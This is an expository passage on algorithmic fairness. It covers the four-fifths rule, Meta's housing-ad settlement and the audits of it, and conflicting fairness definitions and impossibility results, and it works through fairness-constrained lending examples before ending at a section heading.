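The best-known numerical tolerance for unequal selection rates comes from employment. Under the US federal Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures of 1978, a selection rate for any race, sex or ethnic group below four-fifths of the highest group's rate generally counts as evidence of adverse impact. If a company hires 50% of male applicants and 20% of female applicants, the ratio is 0.4, half the threshold of 0.8. Kirat, Tambou and colleagues (2022), in *Fairness and Explainability in Automatic Decision-Making Systems*, trace the threshold to Californian guidelines of 1972.

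The threshold is a rule of thumb for enforcement agencies. Under the Guidelines, a smaller difference may still count as adverse impact if it is both statistically and practically significant, and a larger one may not count if it is based on very few people. An employer with a ratio below 0.8 can also defend the practice as a business necessity. According to Kirat and colleagues, US case law requires a person who sues to identify the specific practice that caused the disparity, support the claim with strong statistics and show that the employer refused a less harmful alternative. They consider an initial case easier to make in Europe, where the claimant doesn't have to isolate one practice. In 2025 and 2026, the US government retreated from rules about outcomes altogether.

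The rule does not cover lending, but it is easy to apply to the lender's figures. With men's approval rate at 70%, women's must be at least 56%. The lender could approve 30 more women from the 0.5 band, which would reduce its expected gain from 120 units to 117. Or it could refuse 38 men from the 0.7 band, which would lower men's rate to 62.4% and raise the ratio to just above 0.8. This would reduce the expected gain by 3.8 units without benefiting any woman. The rule allows either. Making the better-off group worse off to achieve equality is called levelling down, and it became an issue in the most detailed outcome rule that a US court has supervised.

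### Meta's settlement over housing ads

In June 2022, the US government sued Meta, the owner of Facebook, over how it delivered housing ads. An advertiser on Facebook chooses an audience, and Meta's algorithms predict who in it will find the ad relevant. The government alleged that the predictions relied partly on traits such as sex and race, so that the people who saw an ad differed from those eligible to see it. The court approved a settlement within a week, according to the Justice Department's web page on the case. Meta paid a civil penalty of $115,054, the legal maximum, and agreed to stop using one targeting tool for housing ads and to build a "Variance Reduction System".

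"Variance" here does not have its usual statistical meaning. For gender, it is

½ × (|*E*(men) − *D*(men)| + |*E*(women) − *D*(women)|),

where *D* is a gender's share of the views of a particular ad and *E* is its share of the baseline. If the baseline is half men and half women, and men receive 40% of the ad's views, the variance is ½ × (0.1 + 0.1), or 10%. With two genders, it is simply the difference between men's actual and baseline shares.

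Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025) explain in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* that the baseline, *E*, is a group's share of all the ads, from any advertiser, that eligible people saw in the previous 30 days, rather than its share of the eligible people. If the women in an audience spend more time on Facebook and see more ads in general, their expected share of the housing ad is also higher. The rule is therefore meant to remove only the skew specific to that ad.

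#### How the system changes who sees an ad

Whenever Meta has a space to fill, it holds an automated auction among the ads aimed at that user. Each ad's total value is

bid × estimated action rate + quality score,

where the estimated action rate is the predicted chance that the user will do what the advertiser wants, such as click. Suppose an ad has a bid of 10 and a quality score of 0.1, and Meta predicts a 4% chance that a certain woman will click and a 2% chance that a certain man will. The ad is worth 0.5 in her auction and 0.3 in his. If its strongest rival is worth 0.4 in both, she sees the ad and he doesn't, although the advertiser never mentioned gender.

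The system applies a multiplier to the bid. If men have received too few of the ad's views, a multiplier of 1.6 in the man's auction raises the ad's value there to 10 × 1.6 × 0.02 + 0.1, or 0.42, which is enough to win. A machine-learning module adjusts the bid up or down. Meta describes it as offline reinforcement learning, meaning that it learned from records of past actions and their results. According to Imana and colleagues, the module receives the latest variance measurement and a list of numbers that summarises the user, and predicts which adjustment will reduce the variance. It does not receive the user's gender. According to Meta's *An Update on Our Ads Fairness Efforts* (2023), the system repeats the measurement throughout the campaign.

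Meta thus satisfies an outcome rule without using gender in the individual adjustment, although it needs gender to measure the result. It uses the gender that users report and leaves out ad views by people whose gender it does not know. For race, which it doesn't ask about, it uses estimates based on surnames and postcodes.

#### The targets and the reviewer

A joint letter to the court from the U.S. Department of Justice (2023) and Meta set the targets. The settlement requires a certain share of housing ads, rather than all of them, to stay within the tolerance, and this share increased in stages during 2023. The consultancy Guidehouse, as outside reviewer, compared Meta's results with the targets in *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2023) and, after four more reporting periods, in *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2024). The percentages below are the shares of housing ads within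 the tolerance for sex.

| Ads counted | Maximum variance | Target by April 2023 | Achieved, January–April 2023 | Target by December 2023 | Achieved, May–August 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than 1,000 views | 10% | 82.6% | 89.7% | 91.7% | 95.1% |
| More than 1,000 views | 5% | 73.2% | 81.6% | 84.5% | 89.0% |
| At least 300 views | 10% | 80.6% | 87.6% | 90.2% | 93.7% |
| At least 300 views | 5% | 68.5% | 78.1% | 78.3% | 86.3% |

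Meta met all its targets in both periods, including the lower ones for race. The final targets allowed up to 8.3% of the larger ads to exceed a variance of 10% by any amount.

Guidehouse's calculations matched Meta's reported figures exactly, but they started from totals Meta supplied. Guidehouse tested Meta's calculation process on synthetic data because it had no data on individual users from the reporting period. In its 2024 report, Guidehouse noted that Meta measured the baseline from samples of users, some smaller than Meta had requested, and left out some ad views, including those by users of unknown sex. Guidehouse estimated the largest effect the problems in the reporting data could have had and found it smaller than the margin by which Meta had passed.

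Meta proposed the reviewer and pays it, subject to the Justice Department's consent. The department said in a January 2023 press release, *Justice Department and Meta Platforms Inc. Reach Key Agreement*, that Meta must provide any information needed to verify compliance, with the court settling disputes. Imana and colleagues describe a narrower check in practice, in which the reviewer places no test ads, receives no information on costs, and has little means of verifying the totals.

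#### What independent tests found

Imana and colleagues ran tests that any advertiser could repeat. They placed six ads, for products such as hair care, golf and university courses, in two versions that differed only in that one was declared to be about housing, which activated the system. Each version had a budget of $20, ran for 24 hours and went to a list of 30,000 North Carolina voters balanced by race and gender. They ran each pair three times to test for race and three times to test for gender, for a total of 36 pairs.

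For race, the variance was above 10% in all 18 pairs without the system and below 10% in all 18 with it. The gender results are weaker evidence of whether the system works, because the variance was already below 5% in 15 of 18 pairs without it. Outsiders also cannot see Meta's baseline. The researchers estimated it by averaging the results of ads that ran with the system on, which assumes the system broadly works.

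Their findings on cost do not depend on this estimate. With the system on, an ad reached 9.8% fewer people on average, and reaching 1,000 people cost 12% more. They looked more closely at the hair-care ad, which they expected to go mostly to Black women. In all three gender tests of that ad, it reached fewer women and fewer men when the system was on. The settlement does not forbid this levelling down, because it limits differences between groups but sets no minimum for the number of people an ad reaches.

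Imana and colleagues identify two other gaps in the wording. The rule counts views rather than people, so if 100 men each see an ad once and one woman sees it 100 times, the ad counts as equally viewed by men and women. The rule also gives each ad equal weight, whether it has a thousand views or a million. In a sample of 32,867 political ads, the largest 19% accounted for 79% of all views, and 19% is the share that the settlement allows to exceed a variance of 10% for race. Meta could in theory have exempted these ads and still met the target, though Imana and colleagues don't claim that it did.

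The researchers then compared Meta's system with a simple alternative, which split the budget equally among four separate campaigns for Black women, Black men, white women and white men. For the same money, the separate campaigns generally reached more people in every group. The researchers do not offer this as a finished solution, and most advertisers lack the data to do it themselves. But the result suggests that much of the loss of reach came from how Meta chose to comply with the rule, not from the rule itself.

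Meta voluntarily extended the system to US employment and credit ads, without agreed targets. Imana and colleagues ran the hair-care ad again and measured the share of views that went to Black users. It was 60–65% without the system, 55–60% when they labelled the ad as employment or credit, and 43–44% when they labelled it as housing. The system had a much stronger effect under the housing label, where a court could enforce a target. They tested one ad and looked only at race, so the result may not hold for gender.

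The settlement's term, and the court's oversight of Meta's ad delivery with it, was due to end on June 27, 2026.

### Job ads in Europe

The settlement covered only housing in the United States. Gerards and Xenidis describe an earlier experiment in which researchers advertised jobs on Facebook without targeting either gender. In the most extreme cases, the audience for supermarket cashier jobs was 85% women and the audience for lumberjack jobs was 90% men. The campaign group Global Witness later ran similar tests in several European countries, and equality bodies in two of them ruled on the resulting complaints in 2025.

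In February, the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights found that Meta had discriminated indirectly on grounds of sex in how it showed job ads to Dutch users. Meta had not shown that its algorithm avoided reinforcing gender stereotypes. In the autumn, France's Defender of Rights also found indirect discrimination. It recommended that Meta deliver job ads without discriminating and gave the company three months to report on its measures.

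Both bodies applied a rule that is broader than the American settlement but much less exact. Under EU law, a neutral practice is indirect discrimination if it puts one sex at a particular disadvantage, unless it is an appropriate and necessary means to a legitimate aim. The law sets no ratio, baseline or minimum size for an ad. A platform therefore can't avoid the rule by exploiting a gap in a formula, but neither the platform nor an outside tester can calculate in advance whether a 60% male audience for an ad is acceptable. The two bodies also have less power than the American court. The Dutch institute's rulings are not binding, and the Defender of Rights can recommend changes but cannot fine a company that ignores them.

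## What "gender-neutral" can mean

The lender's board's request for gender-neutral outcomes could mean at least six things, and the lender already satisfies some of them. The choice between definitions is an old problem. *The Pokémon Theorem* (Smola and Smola, 2026) reports that researchers in the 1960s and 1970s proposed several definitions of a fair educational or employment test and showed that they could not all hold at once.

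### Six definitions

As before, *A* is an applicant's gender (now *m* or *w*), *D* = 1 means approval and *Y* = 1 means repayment. *S* is the score, and *X* is everything the lender knows about the applicant except gender.

Blindness is the requirement that gender not be an input to the decision:

*D* = *f*(*X*), where *X* does not include *A*.

The lender already meets it. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, consider blindness ineffective because of proxies.

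Under equal selection rates, the lender approves the same share of men and women:

P(*D* = 1 | *A* = *m*) = P(*D* = 1 | *A* = *w*).

A lender with approval rates of 70% and 50% fails the rule. The formula doesn't contain *Y*, so anyone can check compliance without knowing who would have repaid. Hardt and colleagues see the omission of *Y* as a weakness, because a lender could choose 60% of the men carefully and 60% of the women by lottery and still comply. This can happen without malice if the lender has little data on women. The rule also forbids perfect prediction, because a lender that knew who would repay would approve 68% of the men and 60% of the women.

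A narrower version compares only men and women who are equally qualified:

P(*D* = 1 | *A* = *m*, *L* = *l*) = P(*D* = 1 | *A* = *w*, *L* = *l*) for every level *l*.

Here *L* is the qualification someone has chosen to count. If *L* is the repayment band, the lender complies, because it approves everyone in the top two bands and nobody else. If *L* is "at least an even chance of repaying", 400 men and 400 women qualify, and the lender approves 350 of the men (87.5%) and 250 of the women (62.5%), so it does not comply. Whether the same decisions comply therefore depends on how finely *L* divides applicants.

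Equal true-positive rates, which Hardt and colleagues call equal opportunity, make repayment itself the qualification:

P(*D* = 1 | *A* = *m*, *Y* = 1) = P(*D* = 1 | *A* = *w*, *Y* = 1).

The lender approves 285 of the 340 men who would repay (83.8%) and 195 of the 300 women who would (65.0%), so it fails this condition. Equal error rates also require the lender to approve equal shares of the men and women who would default (*Y* = 0). This share, the false-positive rate, is 65 out of 160 for men (40.6%) and 55 out of 200 for women (27.5%).

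Calibration means that a score has the same meaning for both groups:

P(*Y* = 1 | *S* = *s*, *A* = *m*) = P(*Y* = 1 | *S* = *s*, *A* = *w*) for every score *s*.

The example assumes calibration, since 70% of the men and 70% of the women in the 0.7 band repay. Calibration does not limit what the lender does with the score, but a related condition, predictive parity, requires approved men and approved women to repay at the same rate. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, points out that a well-calibrated score can fail this condition. The lender's score narrowly fails it, since 81.4% of the approved men repay, against 78.0% of the approved women. The rates differ because a larger share of the approved men come from the top band.

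If the board chooses equal selection rates and the lender approves the best 60% of each group, it approves 200 men from the 0.9 band and 100 from the 0.7 band, along with all the women in those two bands and 50 women from the 0.5 band. If the board instead chooses equal error rates, the most profitable way to comply is to leave the decisions on women as they are and approve 265 men, of whom 221 repay, instead of 350.

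| Men / women | No constraint | 60% of each group | Equal error rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | 70% / 50% | 60% / 60% | 53% / 50% |
| True-positive rate | 83.8% / 65.0% | 73.5% / 73.3% | 65.0% / 65.0% |
| False-positive rate | 40.6% / 27.5% | 31.3% / 40.0% | 27.5% / 27.5% |
| Repayment among the approved | 81.4% / 78.0% | 83.3% / 73.3% | 83.4% / 78.0% |

Approving 60% of each group also makes the true-positive rates almost equal, but this is a coincidence of the invented figures. It reverses the gap in false-positive rates, so women who will default are now more likely to get a loan than men who will default. This does not clearly favor women, since a default can ruin the borrower as well as cost the lender money. The lender is also no longer blind to gender, because it approves every woman in the 0.7 band but only two-thirds of the men. It could stay blind by approving everyone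 in the 0.7 and 0.5 bands, which would put both selection rates at 80%, but it would expect to lose money on 200 of those loans.

Requiring equal error rates gives no additional woman a loan and takes loans away from 85 men. About 226 of the best 265 men would repay, but the lender has to choose a slightly worse group. Hardt and colleagues see an advantage in this, because poor predictions about women now reduce the lender's profit, which gives it a reason to find features that predict women's repayment better.

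### Why the definitions conflict

No column of the table has equal selection rates and equal error rates together, and a short proof shows why. The people a lender approves are the repayers it approves plus the defaulters it approves. If a group's base rate is *p*, its selection rate is therefore

*q* = *p* × TPR + (1 − *p*) × FPR,

where TPR and FPR are the true-positive and false-positive rates. If these two rates are the same for men and women, subtracting the women's equation from the men's gives

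*q*ₘ − *q*𝓌 = (*p*ₘ − *p*𝓌) × (TPR − FPR).

The selection rates can be equal only if one of the factors on the right is zero, so either the base rates are equal or TPR equals FPR. In the second case, the lender approves defaulters at the same rate as repayers, so its decisions carry no information about repayment. In the last column of the table, the right-hand side is 0.08 × (0.65 − 0.275), or 3 percentage points, which is the remaining gap between 53% and 50%.

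*Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* (Bargh, Choenni and ter Braak, 2026) proves the same result and illustrates it with a bank that preselects mortgage applications. Of the applicants, a third of the 6,000 experienced workers would repay on time, but only a tenth of the 2,000 young workers would. If the bank selects 70% of those who would repay on time and 30% of those who wouldn't in both groups, it selects 43% of the experienced workers and 34% of the young. If it instead selects 30% of each group, while still selecting 70% of those who would repay on time, its false-positive rate is 10% for experienced workers and about 26% for the young. It can equalize both selection rates and error rates by selecting 30% of all applicants at random.

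Bargh and colleagues work at the research centre of the Dutch justice ministry and focus mainly on official practice. They note that the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights recommends checking whether profiling selects groups in proportion to their size, but does not mention error rates. An agency can pass or fail that check whether or not its error rates are equal. Agencies often have to rely on this check, however, because they never learn the true outcome for people they did not investigate. Bargh and colleagues recommend that agencies at least estimate whether base rates differ between groups before interpreting the result.

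The proof concerns exact equality, and most boards would settle for less. Smola and Smola derive how much slack is necessary. For yes-or-no decisions, their bound amounts to

gap in selection rates + larger gap in error rates ≥ gap in base rates × |TPR − FPR|.

The lender's base rates differ by 8 points, so the right-hand side cannot exceed 8 points, and with equal error rates it is only 3. A board that tolerates a 5-point gap in approval rates can therefore also have equal error rates. In the mortgage example, the base rates differ by 23 points, so the bank has to accept a gap of about 9 points to equalize error rates. The impossibility therefore matters much more for some populations than for others.

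#### Calibration against equal scores

Two better-known results concern calibration. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, consider three conditions on a score:

- Calibration within groups: of the men with score *s*, a share *s* has the outcome, and the same is true of the women.
- Balance for the positive class: men and women who have the outcome receive the same average score.
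- Balance for the negative class: men and women who do not have it also receive the same average score.

They prove that all three can hold only if prediction is perfect or the base rates are equal. The lender's score is calibrated but fails both balance conditions. Among applicants who repay, the average score is 0.76 for men and 0.67 for women. Among those who default, it is 0.52 for men and just under 0.50 for women.

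The lender's numbers are enough to follow the proof. If a score is calibrated, the scores in each group add up to the number of people who repay, which is 340 for the men and 300 for the women. Let *x* be the average score of people who default and *y* that of people who repay, and suppose that both are the same for men and women. Then

160*x* + 340*y* = 340 for the men,

200*x* + 300*y* = 300 for the women.

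The only solution is *x* = 0 and *y* = 1, which means that every defaulter must score 0 and every repayer 1, so the lender would have to predict perfectly. If the base rates were equal, the two equations would be the same and would have other solutions. The least useful of these gives everyone the base rate as a score.

Kleinberg and colleagues also prove that a score can come close to meeting all three conditions only if prediction is nearly perfect or the base rates are nearly equal. These results apply to any method of producing scores, so a loan officer who estimates probabilities by hand faces the same conflict.

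#### The quarrel over COMPAS

Chouldechova obtained a similar result for decisions by rearranging the definitions into one equation:

FPR = *p* / (1 − *p*) × (1 − PPV) / PPV × TPR.

Positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of approved applicants who repay. If PPV and TPR are the same for both groups but *p* differs, FPR must differ too. A classifier therefore can't have both predictive parity and equal error rates when base rates differ.

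Chouldechova wanted to explain a dispute about COMPAS, a program that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica found in 2016 that Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to be labelled high-risk. The developer, Northpointe, replied that defendants labelled high-risk reoffended at similar rates regardless of race. Chouldechova confirmed both claims in the records of 6,150 defendants from Broward County, Florida. Because the recorded reoffending rate was 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white ones, a tool with predictive parity was bound to have unequal error rates.

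The usual exceptions are again equal base rates and perfect prediction, and *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* lists only these. The proof in *CS 294*, the slides for a course on fairness in machine learning, does not rule out a third. If a lender never approves anyone who would default, FPR is zero and PPV is 100% for both groups, whatever the base rates. The lender can also equalise true-positive rates while refusing most of the people who would have repaid.

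Smola and Smola also claim that no finite list of criteria can certify fairness. They show that whenever the features of two groups follow different distributions, some comparison between the groups will be unequal, however many others a model has passed. The mathematics is sound, but it relies on an extreme standard of fairness. Few people would call a lender unfair because men and women differ in shoe size. The theorem is still a good argument against treating a completed checklist as proof of fairness, and Smola and Smola conclude that people should choose criteria deliberately for the setting.

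*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* suggests choosing the fairness measure according to how the classifier is used. Equal false-negative rates may matter most for a screening test that leads only to a second look, and equal false-positive rates for detention, where a false positive means holding someone who would not have offended. Calibration matters most for a clinical score that a doctor compares with a single threshold. By this reasoning, the people with the strongest complaint against the lender are those who would have repaid but were refused, which points to equal true-positive rates.

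### Taking the labels as the standard

Counting errors requires a record of the right answers, which the labels in the data provide. *Bias Preservation in Machine Learning*, by Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, divides fairness metrics by how they treat those labels. It calls a metric bias-preserving if a perfect classifier, one that reproduces every label, always satisfies it, and bias-transforming otherwise.

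Equal true-positive rates, equal error rates, calibration and predictive parity are bias-preserving. Equal selection rates are bias-transforming, with or without an adjustment for qualifications. Whether blindness is bias-preserving depends on the case, because a perfect classifier might need gender to make its predictions. Wachter and colleagues count 13 of the 20 metrics in a 2018 review as bias-preserving.

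Whether a classifier has equal error rates can depend on the label. Suppose a model exactly copies the decisions of the loan officers who refused 70 creditworthy people because of career breaks. If the label is "approved by an officer", the model's true-positive rate is 100% and its false-positive rate is zero for both men and women. Its error rates are therefore equal, and an auditor with only the officers' records would find nothing wrong. If the label is "repaid", the same decisions have a true-positive rate of 81.8% for men and 51.0% for women.

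Wachter and colleagues also point out that equal error rates are a special case of selecting equally qualified members of each group at equal rates, with the label as the qualification. A lender that adopts equal error rates has therefore decided, often without noticing, that the label is a legitimate reason to treat people differently. Wachter and colleagues prefer metrics that require someone to openly choose a qualification, such as salary or length of employment, and publish it. They prefer these partly because they read EU law as aiming to reduce existing inequality as well as to prevent new discrimination.

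They concede problems with both kinds of metric, although their terms suggest that one is good and the other bad. Equal selection rates could lead a bank to lend to people whose salaries are too low to repay, and the resulting bankruptcies would deepen the inequality. A developer could also choose a qualification that makes a disparity disappear. Bias-preserving metrics are also difficult to use in practice because refused applicants have no repayment label.

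The division doesn't depend on whether the labels are good or bad. A bias-preserving metric preserves a prejudice if the label is "approved by an officer", and a fact about borrowers if the label is "repaid", though that fact may still result from unequal pay.

### What the data are assumed to show

How far to trust a label depends on how one believes it relates to the quality it is meant to measure. *On the (im)possibility of fairness* (Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian, 2016) distinguishes three spaces. The construct space contains the qualities a decision should ideally be based on, such as knowledge of a job. The observed space contains what can be measured instead, such as years of experience. The decision space contains the outcomes. Since nobody can observe the construct space directly, choosing a definition of fairness requires an assumption about how the measurements relate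 to the qualities of interest.

Friedler and colleagues describe two assumptions. Under "what you see is what you get", measurements reflect people's underlying qualities almost exactly. Under "we're all equal", groups are similar in those qualities, so a large difference in their measurements must come from the measurement process or from earlier discrimination. They define fairness as giving similar decisions to people with similar underlying qualities. They show that one can guarantee this only under the first assumption, while preventing discrimination between groups relies on the second.

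*Avoiding Disparity Amplification under Different Worldviews* (2018) has an example from criminal justice. Suppose two groups reoffend equally often, but the police are much more likely to arrest members of one group for the same crime. A model trained on arrests will rate that group as more dangerous. It could predict arrests with equal error rates for both groups and still lead to longer sentences for people who are no more likely to reoffend.

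In the lender's case, the choice of constraint depends on how one interprets the 8-point gap in repayment. Someone who takes the data at face value will accept different approval rates and ask for calibration or equal error rates, while someone who believes that men and women are equally creditworthy will doubt that the gap is real and ask for equal approval rates. Both beliefs may be wrong, since part of the gap could be real and part an artefact.

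Even if the second belief is right, equal approval rates may not be the best remedy. Suppose women default more only because the lender charges them higher interest. Approving more women at those rates would produce more defaults, whereas charging everyone the same rates would remove the cause. A lender also can't make the assumption true by editing its data. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) cites an experiment by Sariola and colleagues, who resampled hiring data until the groups had equal base rates. The usual measures then showed parity, but a disparity of about 10% remained when they used data from an audit study, in which researchers typically send employers matched applications from different groups.

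### Three hard cases

#### A strength test

Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply to a fire service, and 80 of the men and 40 of the women can lift what the job requires. A test identifies them exactly, and the service hires everyone who passes. Its decisions satisfy blindness, equal error rates, calibration and equal selection among the equally qualified. They fail only equal selection rates, with an impact ratio of 0.5. To meet that definition, the service would have to reject capable men, hire women who can't do the lifting, or both. Most people would probably fault the definition here rather than the test.

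Now suppose the service makes the test harder than the job, so that 70 men and 10 women pass, all of whom can do the work. Predictive parity holds at 100%, and the false-positive rate is zero for both groups. But 87.5% of the capable men pass, compared with only 25% of the capable women. This gap shows up in the true-positive rates only if someone measures what the job requires separately from the test. If "passed the test" is the label, the harder test looks as neutral as the original.

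#### A career break

The officers' rule against career breaks applies equally to men and women, so it satisfies blindness. Whether it satisfies equal selection among the equally qualified depends on what counts as a qualification. If uninterrupted employment counts, the rule passes, because the officers refuse men and women with a break alike. If only the repayment band counts, it fails, because the officers approve 93% of the men in the 0.7 band and 60% of the women.

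The data support the second choice, since people with a break repaid as often as the rest of their band. The question may be harder for an employer. Friedler and colleagues give years of experience as an example of a proxy for job knowledge. A break reduces years of experience, but its effect on knowledge probably depends on the job and the length of the break, and none of the formulas can determine that effect.

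#### A job for which women are better qualified

Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for a job, 40 of the men and 60 of the women can do it, and the employer hires only those 100 people. The impact ratio is 0.67, with men as the disadvantaged group. If the employer instead hired 50 of each, it would turn down ten capable women for ten men who can't do the work. Someone who favors equal selection rates because "we're all equal" has to accept this result or explain why a gap in measured ability is suspicious only when it favors men.

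Blindness can also harm women in such a case. Suppose the employer can't observe ability, and 100 men and 100 women have identical records. Fifty of the men and 60 of the women would succeed. A model that leaves out gender has to score them all at 0.55, which is too high for the men and too low for the women, so it isn't calibrated by gender. If the employer hires only people who score above 0.58, it rejects all 200. A model that used gender would score the women at 0.6, and the employer would hire them.

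The gender-blind credit model that Coots and colleagues trained overestimated the risk of lending to women. *Breaking Taboos in Fair Machine Learning*, by Nyarko, Goel and Sommers, describes the same pattern in court, where tools that ignore gender overestimate how likely women are to reoffend. Using these tools would probably keep more women in jail before trial.

Nyarko and colleagues tested whether people still want blindness to gender and race when they know it can harm disadvantaged groups. They surveyed a representative sample of Americans, as well as computer scientists and lawyers. Most respondents who weren't told about this harm opposed using gender or race in pretrial risk scores, often in moral terms. Other respondents, chosen at random, first read two paragraphs explaining that blindness could lead to higher detention rates for women and Black defendants. Support for using the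 information was much higher among them, by a similar amount in all three samples. Nyarko and colleagues conclude that many people value blindness as a way of protecting disadvantaged groups, not as a principle in itself. The two paragraphs described only cases where blindness harms such groups, so the result doesn't show what people think when using gender would harm women.

Courts have not settled the matter either. In 2016, the Wisconsin Supreme Court held in *State v. Loomis* that a risk tool could take gender into account to improve accuracy without violating due process, but it did not rule on equal protection. Two years later, in the Svea Ekonomi case, a Finnish tribunal did not accept accuracy as a defence for using gender.

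## How the constraint is built into the classifier

If the lender's board chooses equal selection rates, its engineers can change the data before training (pre-processing), change the training itself (in-processing), or keep the trained model and change how its scores become decisions (post-processing). Post-processing is the easiest to work out by hand, and the calculation also gives the highest gain the lender can achieve with its current scores.

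### After training: a threshold for each gender

Without the rule, the lender approves 350 men and 250 women and gains 120 units. Equal numbers of men and women apply, so equal selection rates mean approving as many women as men.

To find the best way of doing so, charge the lender a price λ for every man it approves and pay it λ for every woman. It then maximises

gain − λ × (men approved − women approved).

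This expression is a Lagrangian, which combines an objective with a constraint weighted by a multiplier, here λ. An approved man with repayment probability *p* is now worth *p* − 0.6 − λ, and an approved woman with the same probability is worth *p* − 0.6 + λ. The lender therefore does best to approve men with *p* above 0.6 + λ and women with *p* above 0.6 − λ. λ takes whatever value makes the constraint hold, unlike a penalty fixed in advance.

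If λ is below 0.1, the thresholds move but no decision changes. If it is slightly above 0.1, the lender refuses all the men in the 0.7 band and approves all the women in the 0.5 band, so it approves 200 men and 400 women in total. The lender can approve equal numbers of men and women only if λ is exactly 0.1. The thresholds are then 0.7 for men and 0.5 for women, so 150 men and 150 women are exactly at their thresholds, and the lender can decide their cases at random. For a selection rate of 60%, it approves each of these men with probability two-thirds and each of these women with probability one-third.

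Each of these refusals or extra approvals lowers the lender's gain by 0.1 units, so closing the gap of 100 people lowers it from 120 to 110. No policy based on these scores that approves equal numbers of men and women can achieve a higher gain. The λ term is zero for any such policy, so its gain equals the value of the whole expression, which is at most 120 − 0.1 × 100 = 110 when λ = 0.1.

The cost to the lender is the same at any common selection rate between 50% and 70%, so the board has to choose the rate on grounds other than profit. At 50%, 100 men lose their loans and no additional women get one, whereas at 70%, 100 more women get loans and no men lose theirs.

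The four-fifths rule determines this choice. It compares women's selection rate with 0.8 times men's, so the penalty for approving each man is only 0.8λ. At λ = 0.1, the threshold is again 0.5 for women but 0.68 for men, so every man in the 0.7 band still gets a loan. Approving 30 more women therefore satisfies the rule with the smallest loss, 3 units.

The same reasoning works for other populations. *Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Linear Disparity Constraints via Pre-, In-, and Post-processing* (2024) proves that, for a broad class of group constraints, the most accurate classifier that satisfies the constraint uses a separate threshold for each group. In *Practical Estimation of the Bayes Optimal Fairness-Accuracy Tradeoff with Soft Labels* (2026), the formula for equal selection rates moves each threshold by λ divided by twice the group's share of the population, so a smaller group's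 threshold moves further. With 900 men and 100 women, the women's threshold would move nine times as far as the men's, because each extra approval changes the women's selection rate nine times as much.

Hardt and colleagues introduced a procedure of this kind in 2016 for equalising true-positive rates and error rates. For any trained model, they calculate each group's true-positive and false-positive rates at every possible threshold. To equalise true-positive rates, they choose the most profitable pair of thresholds at which the two groups' rates match. With the lender's figures, this means refusing about 91 men from the 0.7 band, which costs the lender about 9 units and gives no additional woman a loan.

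Equal error rates are harder to achieve because there may be no pair of thresholds at which both rates match. When there is none, Hardt and colleagues use lotteries. To approve only the 265 men that equal error rates allow, the lender can randomly refuse about 11% of the men in the 0.9 band and 42% of those in the 0.7 band.

They tested these rules on 301,536 US credit scores from 2003, with race as the protected attribute. Their simulated lender breaks even when 82% of borrowers avoid default. A single threshold for everyone kept 99.3% of the maximum profit, compared with 92.8% for equal true-positive rates, 80.2% for equal error rates and 69.8% for equal selection rates. The loss from equal selection rates is much larger than the 8% in the invented example, so that example is a poor guide to what a real lender would lose.

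### During training: a game over prices

Group thresholds require the lender to know each applicant's gender when it decides. *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification* (Agarwal, Beygelzimer and colleagues, 2018) introduced a method that needs gender only during training. The method treats training as a game in which a learner chooses a classifier and an opponent raises the penalty for any constraint the classifier breaks. *A Generalised Exponentiated Gradient Approach to Enhance Fairness* (Boubekraoui, d'Aloisio and Di Marco, 2026) describes the opponent as an auditor.

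Both players look at the same Lagrangian,

*L*(*Q*, λ) = error(*Q*) + Σₖ λₖ × (*v*ₖ(*Q*) − *ε*),

where *Q* is a classifier or a lottery over several classifiers, *v*ₖ is the amount by which it departs from equality in constraint *k*, *ε* is the tolerance and λₖ is the price. The learner tries to make *L* small and the auditor tries to make it large. For equal selection rates there are four constraints, because each gender's rate may be neither too far above nor too far below the overall rate. The tolerance applies to the distance from the overall rate, so the gap between men and women can be twice as large, as *BiMi Sheets* (2025), a set of data sheets on such methods, points out. A board that wants a gap of at most 5 points should set *ε* to 2.5.

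Each round has two steps:

1. The learner trains the best classifier for the current prices. In effect, it does ordinary training in which mistakes have different costs for different people. The method "reduces" the constrained problem to a series of these ordinary ones, hence its name.
2. The auditor measures each *v*ₖ and updates a running total θₖ for each constraint, then recalculates the prices:

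θₖ ← θₖ + *η* × (*v*ₖ − *ε*)

λₖ = *B* × exp(θₖ) / (1 + Σⱼ exp(θⱼ))

The step size *η* controls how fast the penalty weights on the constraints change, and *B* caps their sum. Because the update is exponential, the weight on a constraint that the learner keeps violating grows quickly relative to the others.

With equal numbers of men and women, the four multipliers combine into a penalty for approving each man and an equal reward for approving each woman. This penalty has the same effect as λ in the threshold rule. Suppose the lender plays the game using gender as a feature and maximizes its average gain instead of minimizing error, with *η* = 0.5, *B* = 1 and zero tolerance. The first seven rounds are as follows.

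| Round | Surcharge per man and discount per woman | Men approved | Women approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 70% | 50% |
| 2 | 0.04 | 70% | 50% |
| 3 | 0.08 | 70% | 50% |
| 4 | 0.12 | 40% | 80% |
| 5 | 0.04 | 70% | 50% |
| 6 | 0.08 | 70% | 50% |
| 7 | 0.12 | 40% | 80% |

The surcharge rises until it passes 0.1, when the learner switches to a classifier that favors women by 40 points. That gap is twice the original, so it undoes two rounds of increases in the surcharge, and the cycle repeats. No single round produces a compliant classifier, so the method keeps the classifier from every round and picks one at random for each applicant. Over a full cycle, the selection rates average 60% for both genders. In the long run, the lender approves men in the 0.7 band two-thirds of the time and women in the 0.5 band one-third of the time, which is the same lottery as before, with the same gain of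 110. The average gap is still about 3 points after seven rounds, and it falls to 0.2 after 100.

A lender may not want to choose a classifier at random. When the data has only two genders, Agarwal and colleagues suggest trying a range of fixed penalties and keeping the single classifier that best balances accuracy and fairness. In the example, the only choices are a 20-point gap in one direction or a 40-point gap in the other, but real scores are less clustered, so smaller gaps should be possible.

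#### If the classifier cannot see gender

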